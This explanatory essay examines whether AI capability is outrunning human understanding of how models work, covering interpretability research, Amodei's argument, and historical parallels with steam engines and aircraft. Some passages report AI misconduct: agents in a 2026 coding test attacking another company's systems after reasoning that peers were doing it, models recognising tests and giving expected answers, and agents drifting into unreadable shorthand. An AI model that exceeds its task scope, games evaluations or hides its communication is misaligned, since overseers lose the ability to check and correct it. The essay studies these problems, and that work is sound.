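# The gap between building capable AI systems and understanding why they work

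## Kissinger's claim and what it means to understand an AI system

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers that engineers tune on data rather than write by hand. Because nobody writes out the steps, engineers can build a system that does a task well without being able to explain how. Capability is what a system can do, as shown by its performance on tasks. Understanding is people's ability to explain why the system behaves as it does, well enough to predict its behaviour in new cases and change it on purpose. People disagree about how wide the gap between capability and understanding is, whether it is growing and how much it matters.

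Henry Kissinger's *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic in June 2018, was an early statement of the problem for general readers. Kissinger, a historian who had been national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, was 95 and admitted that he had no technical competence in the field. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he recalled that three years before the article he had been about to skip a conference session on AI when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged him to go back in. The speaker described a program that would soon challenge the champions of the board game Go, and insisted that nobody could have programmed its skill in advance; it improved by playing innumerable games against itself. Within months a program named AlphaGo was beating the best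 players in the world. Kissinger began to ask what would happen to history once machines acquired knowledge by processes of their own, for which people might have no category.

Near the end, in the sentence people remember, Kissinger wrote that scientists feel driven to explore what is technically possible and technology companies are preoccupied with vast commercial prospects, so the incentive of both is "to push the limits of discoveries rather than to comprehend them". He gave no evidence for this, such as figures on spending or staff. He also seems to have meant "comprehend" broadly. The surrounding passage is about philosophers, governments and the human condition, so he was complaining at least as much that builders ignore what AI will do to society as that they do not know how it works. The narrower complaint, about how AI works, is easier to check against evidence.

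Elsewhere in the essay, Kissinger worried that AI might produce results nobody intended, change how people think, or reach its goals but be "unable to explain the rationale for its conclusions". He wondered whether its decisions might one day go beyond what human language and reason can explain.

The essay makes one claim about builders' motives and another about the machines, and either could be true without the other. A company might have every reason to study its systems and still find them too complicated to explain, or it might have no such reason even though a modest effort would explain them. Budgets, hiring and publications are evidence of what motivates builders, but only experiments on the networks are evidence of whether people can explain them. If builders lack the motive, money or regulation could narrow the gap, but neither would help much if the systems can't be explained.

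The claim about machines is also ambiguous, because a machine's inability to explain itself is different from people's inability to explain the machine. A thermostat cannot explain how it works, but an electrician can. A chatbot can now give a rationale for almost any answer on request, but the rationale may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Kissinger held both claims until his death in November 2023, and he came to state them more strongly. In *The Metamorphosis* (The Atlantic, 2019), he, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote that AI systems struggle, "perhaps inherently", to explain how they reach their solutions. The three published a book, *The Age of AI*, in 2021. In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, February 2023), they dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that highly complex AI inherently "furthers human knowledge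 but not human understanding", though the same essay allows that models might become fully interpretable. They also predicted that, for the foreseeable future, commercial motives would outrank long-range thinking about AI's implications.

After Kissinger's death, the claim about motives grew to cover rivalry between states. In *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs in November 2024, Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, argued that anyone at the frontier would be tempted to put "speed and secrecy over safety". Their book of the same year took the claim about machines furthest, expressing a fear that people who cannot follow AI's reasoning will return to "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". The reviewer in Publishers Weekly's *Genesis* (2024) quoted that phrase and complained that the book offered very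 little evidence. The complaint is fair, and it applies to the 2018 essay too. Schmidt still held the broad claim about motives when he discussed the book in Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). He said that companies are "trying to maximize their revenue" and go wrong because the questions are social and moral.

The philosopher Yuk Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, replied that the Enlightenment has not ended, because modern technology continues it in another form. He took Kissinger's essay as an invitation to think further, and called for "technodiversity", meaning several traditions of technology instead of a single path on which every country competes. Hui disputes Kissinger's history, but his argument does not refute either claim about AI.

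### How engineers make a neural network

Neither claim is easy to judge without knowing how engineers build such a system. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce the process to four ingredients. The architecture determines which numbers the network multiplies, adds and passes on, and in what order. The data are the examples the network learns from. The task is an objective, a formula that scores how badly the network does on those examples. Engineers call this score the loss. The learning rule adjusts the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the architecture, to reduce the loss. The parameters usually start at random values.

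The smallest possible case has one parameter, w, and a network that multiplies its input by w. Suppose the data contain a single example, in which the input is 2 and the right output is 6, and suppose the loss is the square of the error. If w starts at 1, the network outputs 2, misses by 4 and has a loss of 16. The learning rule then works out the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if w moved a little, and shifts w a small way downhill:

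new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss at old w)

The learning rate, η, is a small number that the engineer chooses. The slope at w = 1 is −16, so with η = 0.05 the first step takes w from 1 to 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. After a few dozen more steps, w is almost exactly 3, where the error is zero.

The procedure found the 3 in this example. A person could have set that number by hand, but a large network has billions of parameters, too many to set that way. The learning rule adjusts all of them together, over and over, across an enormous body of examples. For the language model behind a chatbot, the examples are text and the main objective is to predict the next word. Engineers then tune the model with feedback from people. Because engineers choose the four ingredients and the procedure finds the numbers, Dario Amodei, who runs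 the AI company Anthropic, describes such systems as grown rather than built.

### Why "black box" misleads

The parameters stop changing when training ends, and anyone who has the file can read them. Here are all nine parameters of an invented network that takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs one number.

| Neuron | Multiplies x by | Multiplies y by | Weight in the final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
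| A | 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.5 |

A neuron is one unit of the network. Each neuron in the table adds its two products and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The network then multiplies each neuron's output by the weight in the last column and adds the three results. For x = 4 and y = 1, neuron A outputs 7, B outputs 9 and C outputs 6, so the answer is 2.8 − 1.8 + 3 = 4. For x = 2 and y = 5, the neurons output 17, 9 and 0, so the answer is 6.8 − 1.8 + 0 = 5.

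That account is complete. It includes every parameter and every activation (a number that a neuron outputs for a particular input), but it explains why the first answer was 4 only in terms of arithmetic.

The network returns the larger of its two inputs. Neurons A and B together reconstruct y, because 0.4A − 0.2B = y as long as neither neuron's total is negative. Neuron C adds x − y when x is larger. Neither A nor B stands for anything on its own. Neuron A, for example, computes x + 3y, a quantity nobody has a name for. Large networks may be even harder to understand if, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, they store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them.

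Anyone who has the explanation can predict the output for 310 and 87 without doing the sums. They can also make the network return the smaller number by changing the last column to −0.2, 0.6 and −0.5. But the explanation fails for some negative inputs. Given −1 and −2, the original network outputs 1 instead of −1. The totals in A and B are both negative, so the two neurons output zero and no longer reconstruct y. This cannot happen when both inputs are zero or above, so someone who tested the explanation only on positive numbers would miss this failure.

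Explanations of this sort are hard to find even for surprisingly small networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* introduced a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task, as test cases for complete explanations. The largest one that the Center believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The Center reasoned that fully understanding a model with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become pretty easy before anyone fully understands one with billions. Full understanding is a demanding standard, and much of the argument about AI is over whether people need anything so strict.

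Simon and colleagues write that complexity, not opacity, is the obstacle to understanding deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). They write that "Nothing about the learning process is hidden". Researchers already have the equations that govern training, whereas in most complex systems they have to infer the equations from observation. They can also record every parameter, activation and loss value as training proceeds. People still often call neural networks black boxes, meaning devices that can be observed only through their inputs and outputs, and the paper itself begins by calling deep learning a famously black-box method.

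The people with complete access to AI systems say they cannot explain them. When Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked of ChatGPT, in The Wall Street Journal, "What obscure knowledge is it hiding?", they were wrong to treat the difficulty as concealment, which access would solve. "Black box" describes a model as seen by a customer who reaches it over the internet and sees only its replies. The company can see every parameter but has far too many to examine. Reading one per second, day and night, a person would need about 32 years to get through a billion, and would end up with only a list of numbers.

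### What there is to understand

The definition of understanding at the start of this section has two parts, prediction and purposeful change, because each is too easy to satisfy alone. Running a copy of a network predicts its output perfectly but doesn't explain why the output is what it is. An explanation has to predict the output without reproducing every step. Simon and colleagues similarly remark that a map as detailed as the world would be the size of the world and of little use. Engineers can also easily change a network's behaviour by training it further on corrected examples until a fault goes away, but they may have no idea what else they altered. Changing it on purpose means knowing beforehand what will change and what will stay the same.

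It also matters what a person is trying to understand. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Schmidt described halicin, an antibiotic that MIT scientists found by using neural networks to search some 100 million compounds. Kissinger interrupted to say that the scientists knew that it worked but "they do not know why". That "why" could refer to at least three questions. The first is how halicin kills bacteria, which microbiologists can study in a laboratory without examining the network. The second is why this network scored halicin so highly, which does require examining the network. The third is why training on known compounds produces a network that can recognise new antibiotics at all.

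These questions concern different objects: the results, the trained model and the training process.

Understanding the training process means knowing why it works. Someone with this understanding could predict how well a network would perform before paying to train it, and could calculate settings such as the learning rate. Engineers mostly cannot do this. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, concede that people still find training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little role in daily practice. They hope for a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would predict how training goes on average but not what happens to individual parameters.

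Understanding the trained model means knowing how one particular network gets from its input to its answer, as with the table of nine parameters. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do this for real networks by studying their internal parts. It does not require a theory of training. The table could be explained without knowing how anyone arrived at its numbers. Even a perfect theory of training would not explain a particular network, just as a physicist who can predict the pressure of a gas does not know where each molecule is.

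Understanding the results means knowing why a move, a drug or a proof is right. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules of chess and became the world's strongest player in less than a day, as Kissinger and his co-authors recount in The Atlantic. Chess experts then studied its moves, hoping to use them in their own games. They needed only the moves and a chessboard, not the system's parameters. A player who understands such a move can say in which similar positions it would be a blunder, and a mathematician who understands a proof can say which step would fail without a given assumption. It is possible to know that a result is correct without understanding it. A computer can confirm a theorem by checking every line of its proof, while the mathematicians who read the proof may still be unable to say why the theorem is true.

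## The view that capability is outrunning understanding

People who think that capability is outrunning understanding usually mean understanding of the trained model, not of the training process or the results. They accept that researchers learn more about networks every year, but they think the networks are improving faster than the research, so people will come to depend on very powerful systems that nobody can check.

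### Amodei's race

Amodei, who heads a company that builds such systems, made this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be. His argument has four premises.

1. Engineers grow models rather than build them, so nobody knows in any detail why a model does what it does.
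2. Without that knowledge, nobody can reliably foresee harmful behaviour or rule it out.
3. Researchers have begun to find out how models work, but they may need another 5 to 10 years to make tools that reliably diagnose problems in very advanced ones.
4. Very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

If this is true, companies will deploy very powerful systems before anyone can examine them properly, unless interpretability research speeds up or AI progress slows down. Amodei called this "a race between interpretability and model intelligence".

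The comparison with growing comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the first researchers to try to work out systematically what every part of a network does. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where a plant grows but not its exact shape. Engineers similarly set the conditions of training, and the mechanism emerges by itself. When a model summarises a financial document, Amodei wrote, nobody can say precisely why it picked one word over another or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He acknowledged that people also understand economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain in principle but not in detail. Anyone making the argument therefore has to explain why not knowing the details is dangerous in the case of AI.

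Amodei's reason is that the usual way of checking a model, giving it tasks and watching what it does, fails for the behaviour that matters most. A model that had learned to deceive would behave well while engineers watched. He compared the method to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which yields some information but is unreliable. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help its makers want it to refuse, raise a similar difficulty. The number of possible tricks is huge, and engineers discover that one works only by trying it. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model holds, they might be able to block all the tricks systematically. Amodei also said that the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that business.

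Opacity also makes it hard to find the evidence that would settle whether the danger is real. Amodei conceded that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in real-world conditions. There were experiments in which researchers had steered the training somewhat artificially, and theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable. He sympathised with both reactions. This is a weak point in his case, because being unable to rule out a danger is not a reason to expect it.

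Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were working on a coding test in July 2026 when they attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The case supports Amodei's fear that models will do things their makers did not intend and cannot foresee. It counts somewhat against his guess that evidence of such behavior would most likely come from interpretability, because investigators learned of the agent's reasoning by reading what it had written.

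### What researchers had found by 2025

Amodei's third premise rests on a short history of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers studying image-recognition networks found neurons that represented recognisable things, including one that detected cars partly by checking for wheels underneath. In language models, most neurons responded to unrelated words and ideas, which Amodei attributed to superposition. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere made more progress with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split activations into many features, patterns that each seem to represent one concept. Anthropic's team found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Some of the concepts were subtle, such as hedging or hesitating, or genres of music that express discontent. The researchers could also strengthen individual features, and when they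 strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Amodei estimated that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million come to 3 per cent at most. Even that figure may overstate what researchers understood, because a list of concepts does not explain what a network does with them. To explain that, researchers need to trace circuits, the connected features that carry out a step of the computation. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the model activates a feature for Dallas, which triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin. By April 2025 researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

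Partial knowledge was already of some use. In one experiment at Anthropic, a team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei hoped to turn this kind of diagnosis into something like a medical scan, which engineers would run before and after treating a model. He added that engineers should not train a model directly on the scan's results, because the model may learn to produce good scans, and the scan would then no longer be an independent check. Commercial pressure could make this condition hard to keep.

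### How long the lag would be

In 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly that such a scan would work within 5 to 10 years, which would be between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, very powerful AI would arrive three to nine years before the means of checking it.

That comparison slightly exaggerates the lag, because 2027 is the early end of the forecast for the geniuses, while 2030 is towards the late end of the forecast for the scan. Anthropic also wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, a more ambitious goal than Amodei's bet. The forecast about AI itself has held up well. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, which Axios describes as AI with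 human-like power.

Amodei wanted to shorten the lag by speeding up interpretability research and gaining more time for it. He asked more researchers to join the field and urged rival companies to spend more on it. He also wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices and to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He argued that if democracies had a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it for interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Even the shortest lag implied by his own dates is longer than that lead, so his plan also depends on faster research. In a footnote he doubted that companies would slow down at all, even within democracies, because resisting the market feels like trying "to stop a freight train with your toe".

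These dates show a time lag but not whether the gap is growing, since understanding can improve quickly and still arrive too late. Amodei pointed out that by April 2025 people could trace a model's reasoning and pick out millions of concepts inside it, which nobody could do a year earlier.

### Three trends that could widen the gap

Amodei treated the gap in understanding AI as one that enough research could close. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in a June 2026 editorial in the journal Science, *A narrowing window to understand AI*, that changes in AI itself are also widening the gap. Horvitz (2024) had already written in *A Moment in Time for AI* that capabilities were emerging "faster than our understanding of their underlying principles", but he called the period exciting, whereas the editorial was a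 warning. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* summarises the editorial's argument, which is based on three trends.

AI systems now design and refine other AI systems. Engineers do not know how a trained network works, but until recently they at least chose its architecture, data, objective and learning rule, and had some reason for each choice. Suppose an AI system tries ten thousand variations on a learning rule and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss. The engineers can confirm that the new rule is better, but they do not know why. If that rule then trains the system that searches for the next rule, people understand even less about how the next rule was found. Horvitz and West use the term "operational opacity" for this situation, in which people can still see the results but find it harder to explain the mechanism that produced them.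 They suggested that systems which contribute to their own development should also produce explanations that people can examine, though whether those explanations can be trusted is a separate question.

Horvitz and West worried that models are becoming aware of when they are being tested and could give the answers evaluators expect, so they wanted tests that look more like real use. AI is also increasingly used to evaluate AI. The people investigating why AI agents had misbehaved in the Hugging Face attack had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", according to Axios.

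Another trend is the growth of societies of agents that work and communicate with one another. Horvitz and West expect that agents' messages may drift away from the language and patterns of reasoning that people know. The agents would still understand one another, and the group would still behave coherently, but an observer could not follow how it reached a decision. Horvitz and West call this interactional opacity. After the July attack, investigators knew that an agent had treated its peers' conduct as a reason to continue because it had written this down in more or less ordinary English. Had the agents used a shorthand of their own, investigators could have learned very little from the same record. Horvitz and West asked researchers to study these populations and to encourage forms of communication that people can read.

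In the remaining trend, machines learn more about people. Agents that stay active for long periods and take part in someone's daily life can build a detailed model of that person. Horvitz and West wrote that such a model may cover a person's tastes and also deeper motives, among them fear, uncertainty and the wish to belong. The person learns much less about the agent. This imbalance matters for oversight because people have little reason to question a system they find agreeable and usually right. Kissinger had accused scientists and companies of not caring to understand the technology. Horvitz and West feared that its users will also "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

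AI's role in building and judging AI is the best supported of the three trends because it is already happening. The drift of agents' language away from human language and the public's loss of interest are forecasts. TechRadar goes further and describes human understanding of AI as shrinking, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account of rapid progress. People can know more about AI each year and still understand a smaller share of it, because there is more to understand.

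### Why capability can grow without understanding

The usual explanation for how engineers could build capable AI systems without knowing how they work comes from Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes, citing four examples, that general methods using more and more computing power work best in the end, "by a large margin".

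| Task | Methods built on human knowledge | What beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs that exploited the special structure of the game | Massive, deep search, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Programs that used knowledge of the game to avoid search | Search combined with learning by self-play, some 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Rules about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s on, and later deep learning |
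| Vision | Searches for edges, cylinder-like shapes and other hand-designed features | Deep networks with very few built-in assumptions |

In each case, Sutton argued, researchers built what they knew into the program. This helped at first and was satisfying, but then progress levelled off. The breakthrough came from people who relied instead on search and learning, both of which improve as computing gets cheaper.

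Suppose the price of computing halves every two years. A researcher who spends two years building expert knowledge into a program, and so doubles its efficiency, gains what a rival gets by waiting. After ten years, the rival can buy 32 times as much computing for the same money. The researcher can too, but Sutton thought that built-in knowledge complicates a program and makes it worse at using the extra computing. He wrote that building in knowledge and relying on more computing need not conflict in principle, but they do in practice because time spent on one is not spent on the other.

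A programmer who writes a rule into a chess program understands at least that rule, but one who lets the program find its own rules doesn't need to understand any of them. Capability can therefore grow faster than understanding, because the method that works best also requires the least insight from its designers. This also explains what Kissinger complained about without assuming greed or carelessness. If Sutton is right, a company that waited to understand each system before building the next would lose to one that bought more computers.

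However, Sutton was writing about knowledge of the task, such as how chess works. His four examples do not bear on whether knowledge of the trained network, such as how a particular program plays chess, is useful or attainable. He also did not dismiss every kind of insight. He noted that successful vision networks kept the notion of convolution, in which the network looks for the same pattern at every position in an image. And he wanted researchers to study how discovery happens, which is a kind of understanding of the training process.

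Rich Sutton was pessimistic about understanding what a network learns. In "The Bitter Lesson", he wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should stop trying to find simple ways to think about them. Taken literally, this would make much of mechanistic interpretability a waste of time. But his evidence shows only that people fail when they try to build such contents in by hand, and finding them in a trained network may be easier. Nobody could have written down in advance the pattern of activations that Claude 3 Sonnet uses to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, but researchers found it after the model was trained.

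### Do builders want to understand?

Figures that bear on Kissinger's claim about builders' motives now exist for papers, staff and money. None of them measures motives directly.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest meetings in the field, received 19,525 submissions for 2026 and accepted 5,357, according to its fact sheet (ICLR, 2026). In *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum user called root sorted a slightly larger set of 19,658 submissions by main subject. Of these, 3,962 (20 per cent) were about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, nearly six times as many as the 689 (3.5 per cent) about explainable AI. The categories are crude, because a paper on foundation models may try to explain them, and explainable AI includes work on small systems that few people worry about.

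The growth of safety research is more encouraging for understanding AI than its current size. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a group that tracks research worldwide, found that safety research grew fast up to the end of 2023 but was still tiny beside AI research as a whole. Safety papers of all kinds rose from about 0.3 per cent of those accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to about 8 per cent in 2026, and interpretability was their most common subject over that period.

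Figures on staff are much rougher. In 2025 perhaps 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at organisations devoted to it, about 120 of them in groups that dealt mainly with interpretability. These figures leave out many academics and don't show much about the balance between safety and other work inside the companies that build the models. Published papers don't settle this either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to measure the share from companies' research output, but cautions that the number may have little to do with what people want to know. Companies have good reason to publish their safety work and keep their best methods for building models secret, so their papers probably make them look more interested in safety than they are.

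Funding follows a similar pattern, with larger numbers. Goodfire, a start-up whose whole business is interpretability, raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, as its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports, and Anthropic was among the investors. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Eric Schmidt, one of Kissinger's co-authors, among the backers of that round. The two rounds total $200 million, while large technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, much of it for AI.

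AI companies spend much more on building and running models than on understanding them, but this does not prove that they are indifferent to understanding. Amodei noted that researchers can do much interpretability work without huge computing resources, so even a company that cared a great deal about understanding its models would spend most of its money on other things.

There is also direct evidence against Kissinger. Axios reports that every leading laboratory now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing, and Google DeepMind has publicly released a large set of interpretability tools. Anthropic planned to sell the results. Amodei expected interpretability to give his company an advantage in industries where customers value an explanation for a decision, and he told competitors who disliked the prospect to invest in it themselves. Goodfire also advertises practical benefits,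 including a training method that halved how often a language model made things up.

The most telling case is OpenAI, whose staff were scrambling in summer 2026 to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including the chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026). That is over four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The talks failed because Goodfire's managers expected to do better by staying independent and selling to several developers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire will instead place researchers inside OpenAI to examine models during training and look for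 behaviour that ordinary monitoring misses. Most of the findings will go to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire intends to publish some.

So a leading company was willing to pay billions for understanding, but it made the offer after its systems had gone wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model using people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety topic. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the increase to the method becoming standard practice. The industry adopted it because it made models more useful, even though it changes what a model does without explaining why the model behaved as it did before or what else has changed.

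Kissinger's sentence is too sweeping if it means that builders have no reason to understand their systems. They have reasons, and these grow stronger when ignorance costs them money. But a company gains from understanding only as far as it improves a product or prevents an embarrassing failure, while much of the harm from a poorly understood system may fall on other people. Universities do not reliably supply the missing research. Amodei complained of resistance in academia too, citing reports that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability for what looked like a pretext.

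### Where the other views disagree

Amodei and Goodfire both describe today's lack of understanding as unprecedented in the history of technology. People who think working technology normally comes before its theory disagree. They can accept that engineers do not know why their networks work and still expect an explanation to follow, as it has for other inventions.

People who think trained networks can be understood in detail reject Amodei's third premise, or at least his dates. In October 2026 the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that networks are far tidier inside than almost everyone had assumed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports his preliminary estimate that most neurons in one large language model have a single main job. It also reports a reply from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, that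 this does not much change the big picture. Bryon Aragam of the University of Chicago's business school disputes the idea that powerful networks have to be opaque. In Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box*, he says that engineers can build the biggest, deepest network they like and "still have interpretability baked in from the beginning".

People who think partial understanding is enough reject the second premise, that nobody can safely rely on a system without knowing its mechanism. The physicist Matthew Schwartz goes further and calls the wish to understand AI in human terms short-sighted, a bias in favour of our own kind of mind. Amodei and Horvitz are closer to the moderate version of this view than their warnings suggest. Amodei wrote that the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance in understanding makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems, and Horvitz and West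 think even partial understanding helps people catch risks early. They disagree with the moderates about how much understanding is enough for systems as capable as those companies are now building.

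## The view that working technology usually comes before its theory

Steam engines, aircraft and aspirin all came into wide use before experts could explain them. These cases count against Amodei's claim that people's ignorance of how AI works is "essentially unprecedented".

### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of a mine. Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published the first general theory of such engines 112 years later, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*. By then steam engines were draining mines, driving ships, forging iron and spinning cloth, but Carnot complained that "their theory is very little understood" and that people were still trying to improve them "almost by chance".

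Trial and error had greatly improved steam engines. The engineer John Smeaton carefully measured existing engines, and an engine built in 1775 produced 72 horsepower on roughly 60 per cent of the coal that its predecessors had burned to produce 60 horsepower, according to Technics History's *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021). James Watt's improvement was bigger. Newcomen's engine sprayed cold water into the cylinder at every stroke to condense the steam, so the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, but Watt had some science to help him. He experimented with heat while talking to Joseph Black, a pioneer of the subject, as a short history from the University of Houston recounts.

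Early steam engines wasted fuel because engineers did not fully understand them. Some turned as little as 3 per cent of the heat into work, according to the American Physical Society's history column *June 12, 1824* (2009). Watt saw the value of insulation as early as 1769, but engineers adopted it only sporadically, which Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) attributes to the lack of a sound theory.

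Poor understanding of steam boilers also led to deaths. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an earlier historian's estimate that boiler explosions on American steamboats killed 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Many people believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that fresh water entering a hot boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people, and the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 its team ran experiments, including blowing up boilers in a quarry, and disproved both theories. They found that adding water lowered the pressure, and that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But the Institute printed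 only 500 copies of the report, and confusion persisted on the rivers for at least another decade.

Steamboats still became safer. Langlois and colleagues calculate that explosions on the western rivers killed about 0.6 people per million person-miles in 1825 and about 0.08 in 1851, the year before Congress passed the first effective safety law. Much of this improvement came from many small changes made by mechanics. Crews knew that explosions happened when the boiler was low on water, but not why, and around 1850 owners widely adopted a pump that kept the boiler full while a boat was docked. But traffic grew faster than the death rate fell, and the same figures imply that deaths rose from about 30 in 1825 to more than 250 in 1850.

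Nancy Leveson, who studies safety engineering at MIT, argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that attempts to make boilers safer failed until well after the middle of the century because engineers did not understand what went on inside them. The river figures suggest that this is too strong. Her more useful point is that engineers quickly learned about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder, but people died because nobody understood corrosion or the build-up of pressure in a boiler. A captain could not have used a general theory of engines to predict that his boiler was about to burst.

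Carnot's theory answered a different question, which was whether engines could go on improving for ever. He imagined an ideal engine that produces work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one, and that can also run backwards, using up work to carry the heat back. Suppose someone built a better engine, which got more work from the same heat. Part of its output could drive the ideal engine in reverse and return all the heat to the hot body. The rest would be work obtained from nothing, over and over again. Carnot took this to be impossible, so no engine can beat the ideal one, whether it uses steam, air or alcohol. Only the two temperatures matter. In modern terms:

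maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold body ÷ temperature of the hot body)

With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), the limit on an engine's efficiency is about 19 per cent. With steam at 160 °C, it is 30 per cent. Someone who knows this will work on making the steam hotter and stop looking for a fluid that could beat the limit.

APS notes that Carnot's theory led to no better engines in the short term, and that he wrongly thought of heat as a weightless fluid. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used his work to found modern thermodynamics in the 1840s and 1850s. Carnot's ideas also inspired Rudolf Diesel to design a much hotter and more efficient engine in the 1890s, about 180 years after Newcomen's.

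### Aircraft

The basic equations of airflow were published before aircraft existed, but nobody could solve them for a real wing. Leonhard Euler published equations for the flow of a frictionless fluid in the 1750s, and Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes added friction in the 19th century. Theoretical analysis therefore "played no role" in the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Theories of Flight*. The brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they designed and found that the data of several respected researchers were wrong.

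A usable theory followed almost at once. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl explained that friction matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the surface. By 1906 Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski had a formula for lift:

lift per metre of wingspan = air density × speed × circulation

Circulation measures how much faster the air moves above the wing than below it. Suppose a wing measures 2 metres from front to back, the air above it moves on average 10 metres per second faster than the air below, and the aircraft flies at 50 metres per second. The circulation is 10 × 2 = 20. Air has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, so each metre of wingspan provides 1.2 × 50 × 20 = 1,200 newtons of lift, enough to hold up about 122 kilograms.

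British theorists did not accept circulation in a frictionless fluid as an explanation of lift, because such a fluid has no way of starting to circulate. A review in *Flying* magazine of David Bloor's book *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* describes the dispute. While the British tried to derive lift at every angle from the full equations, Prandtl's group in Göttingen settled for simple formulas that worked at the small angles at which aircraft normally fly. Manufacturers largely ignored both groups and built tens of thousands of aeroplanes. In 1925 the British theorist Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that they had "next to no idea" why a wing lifts, although German engineers could already calculate how much it would. Theory lagged behind aircraft by about three years if understanding means good predictions, and by more than 20 if it means a derivation from first principles.

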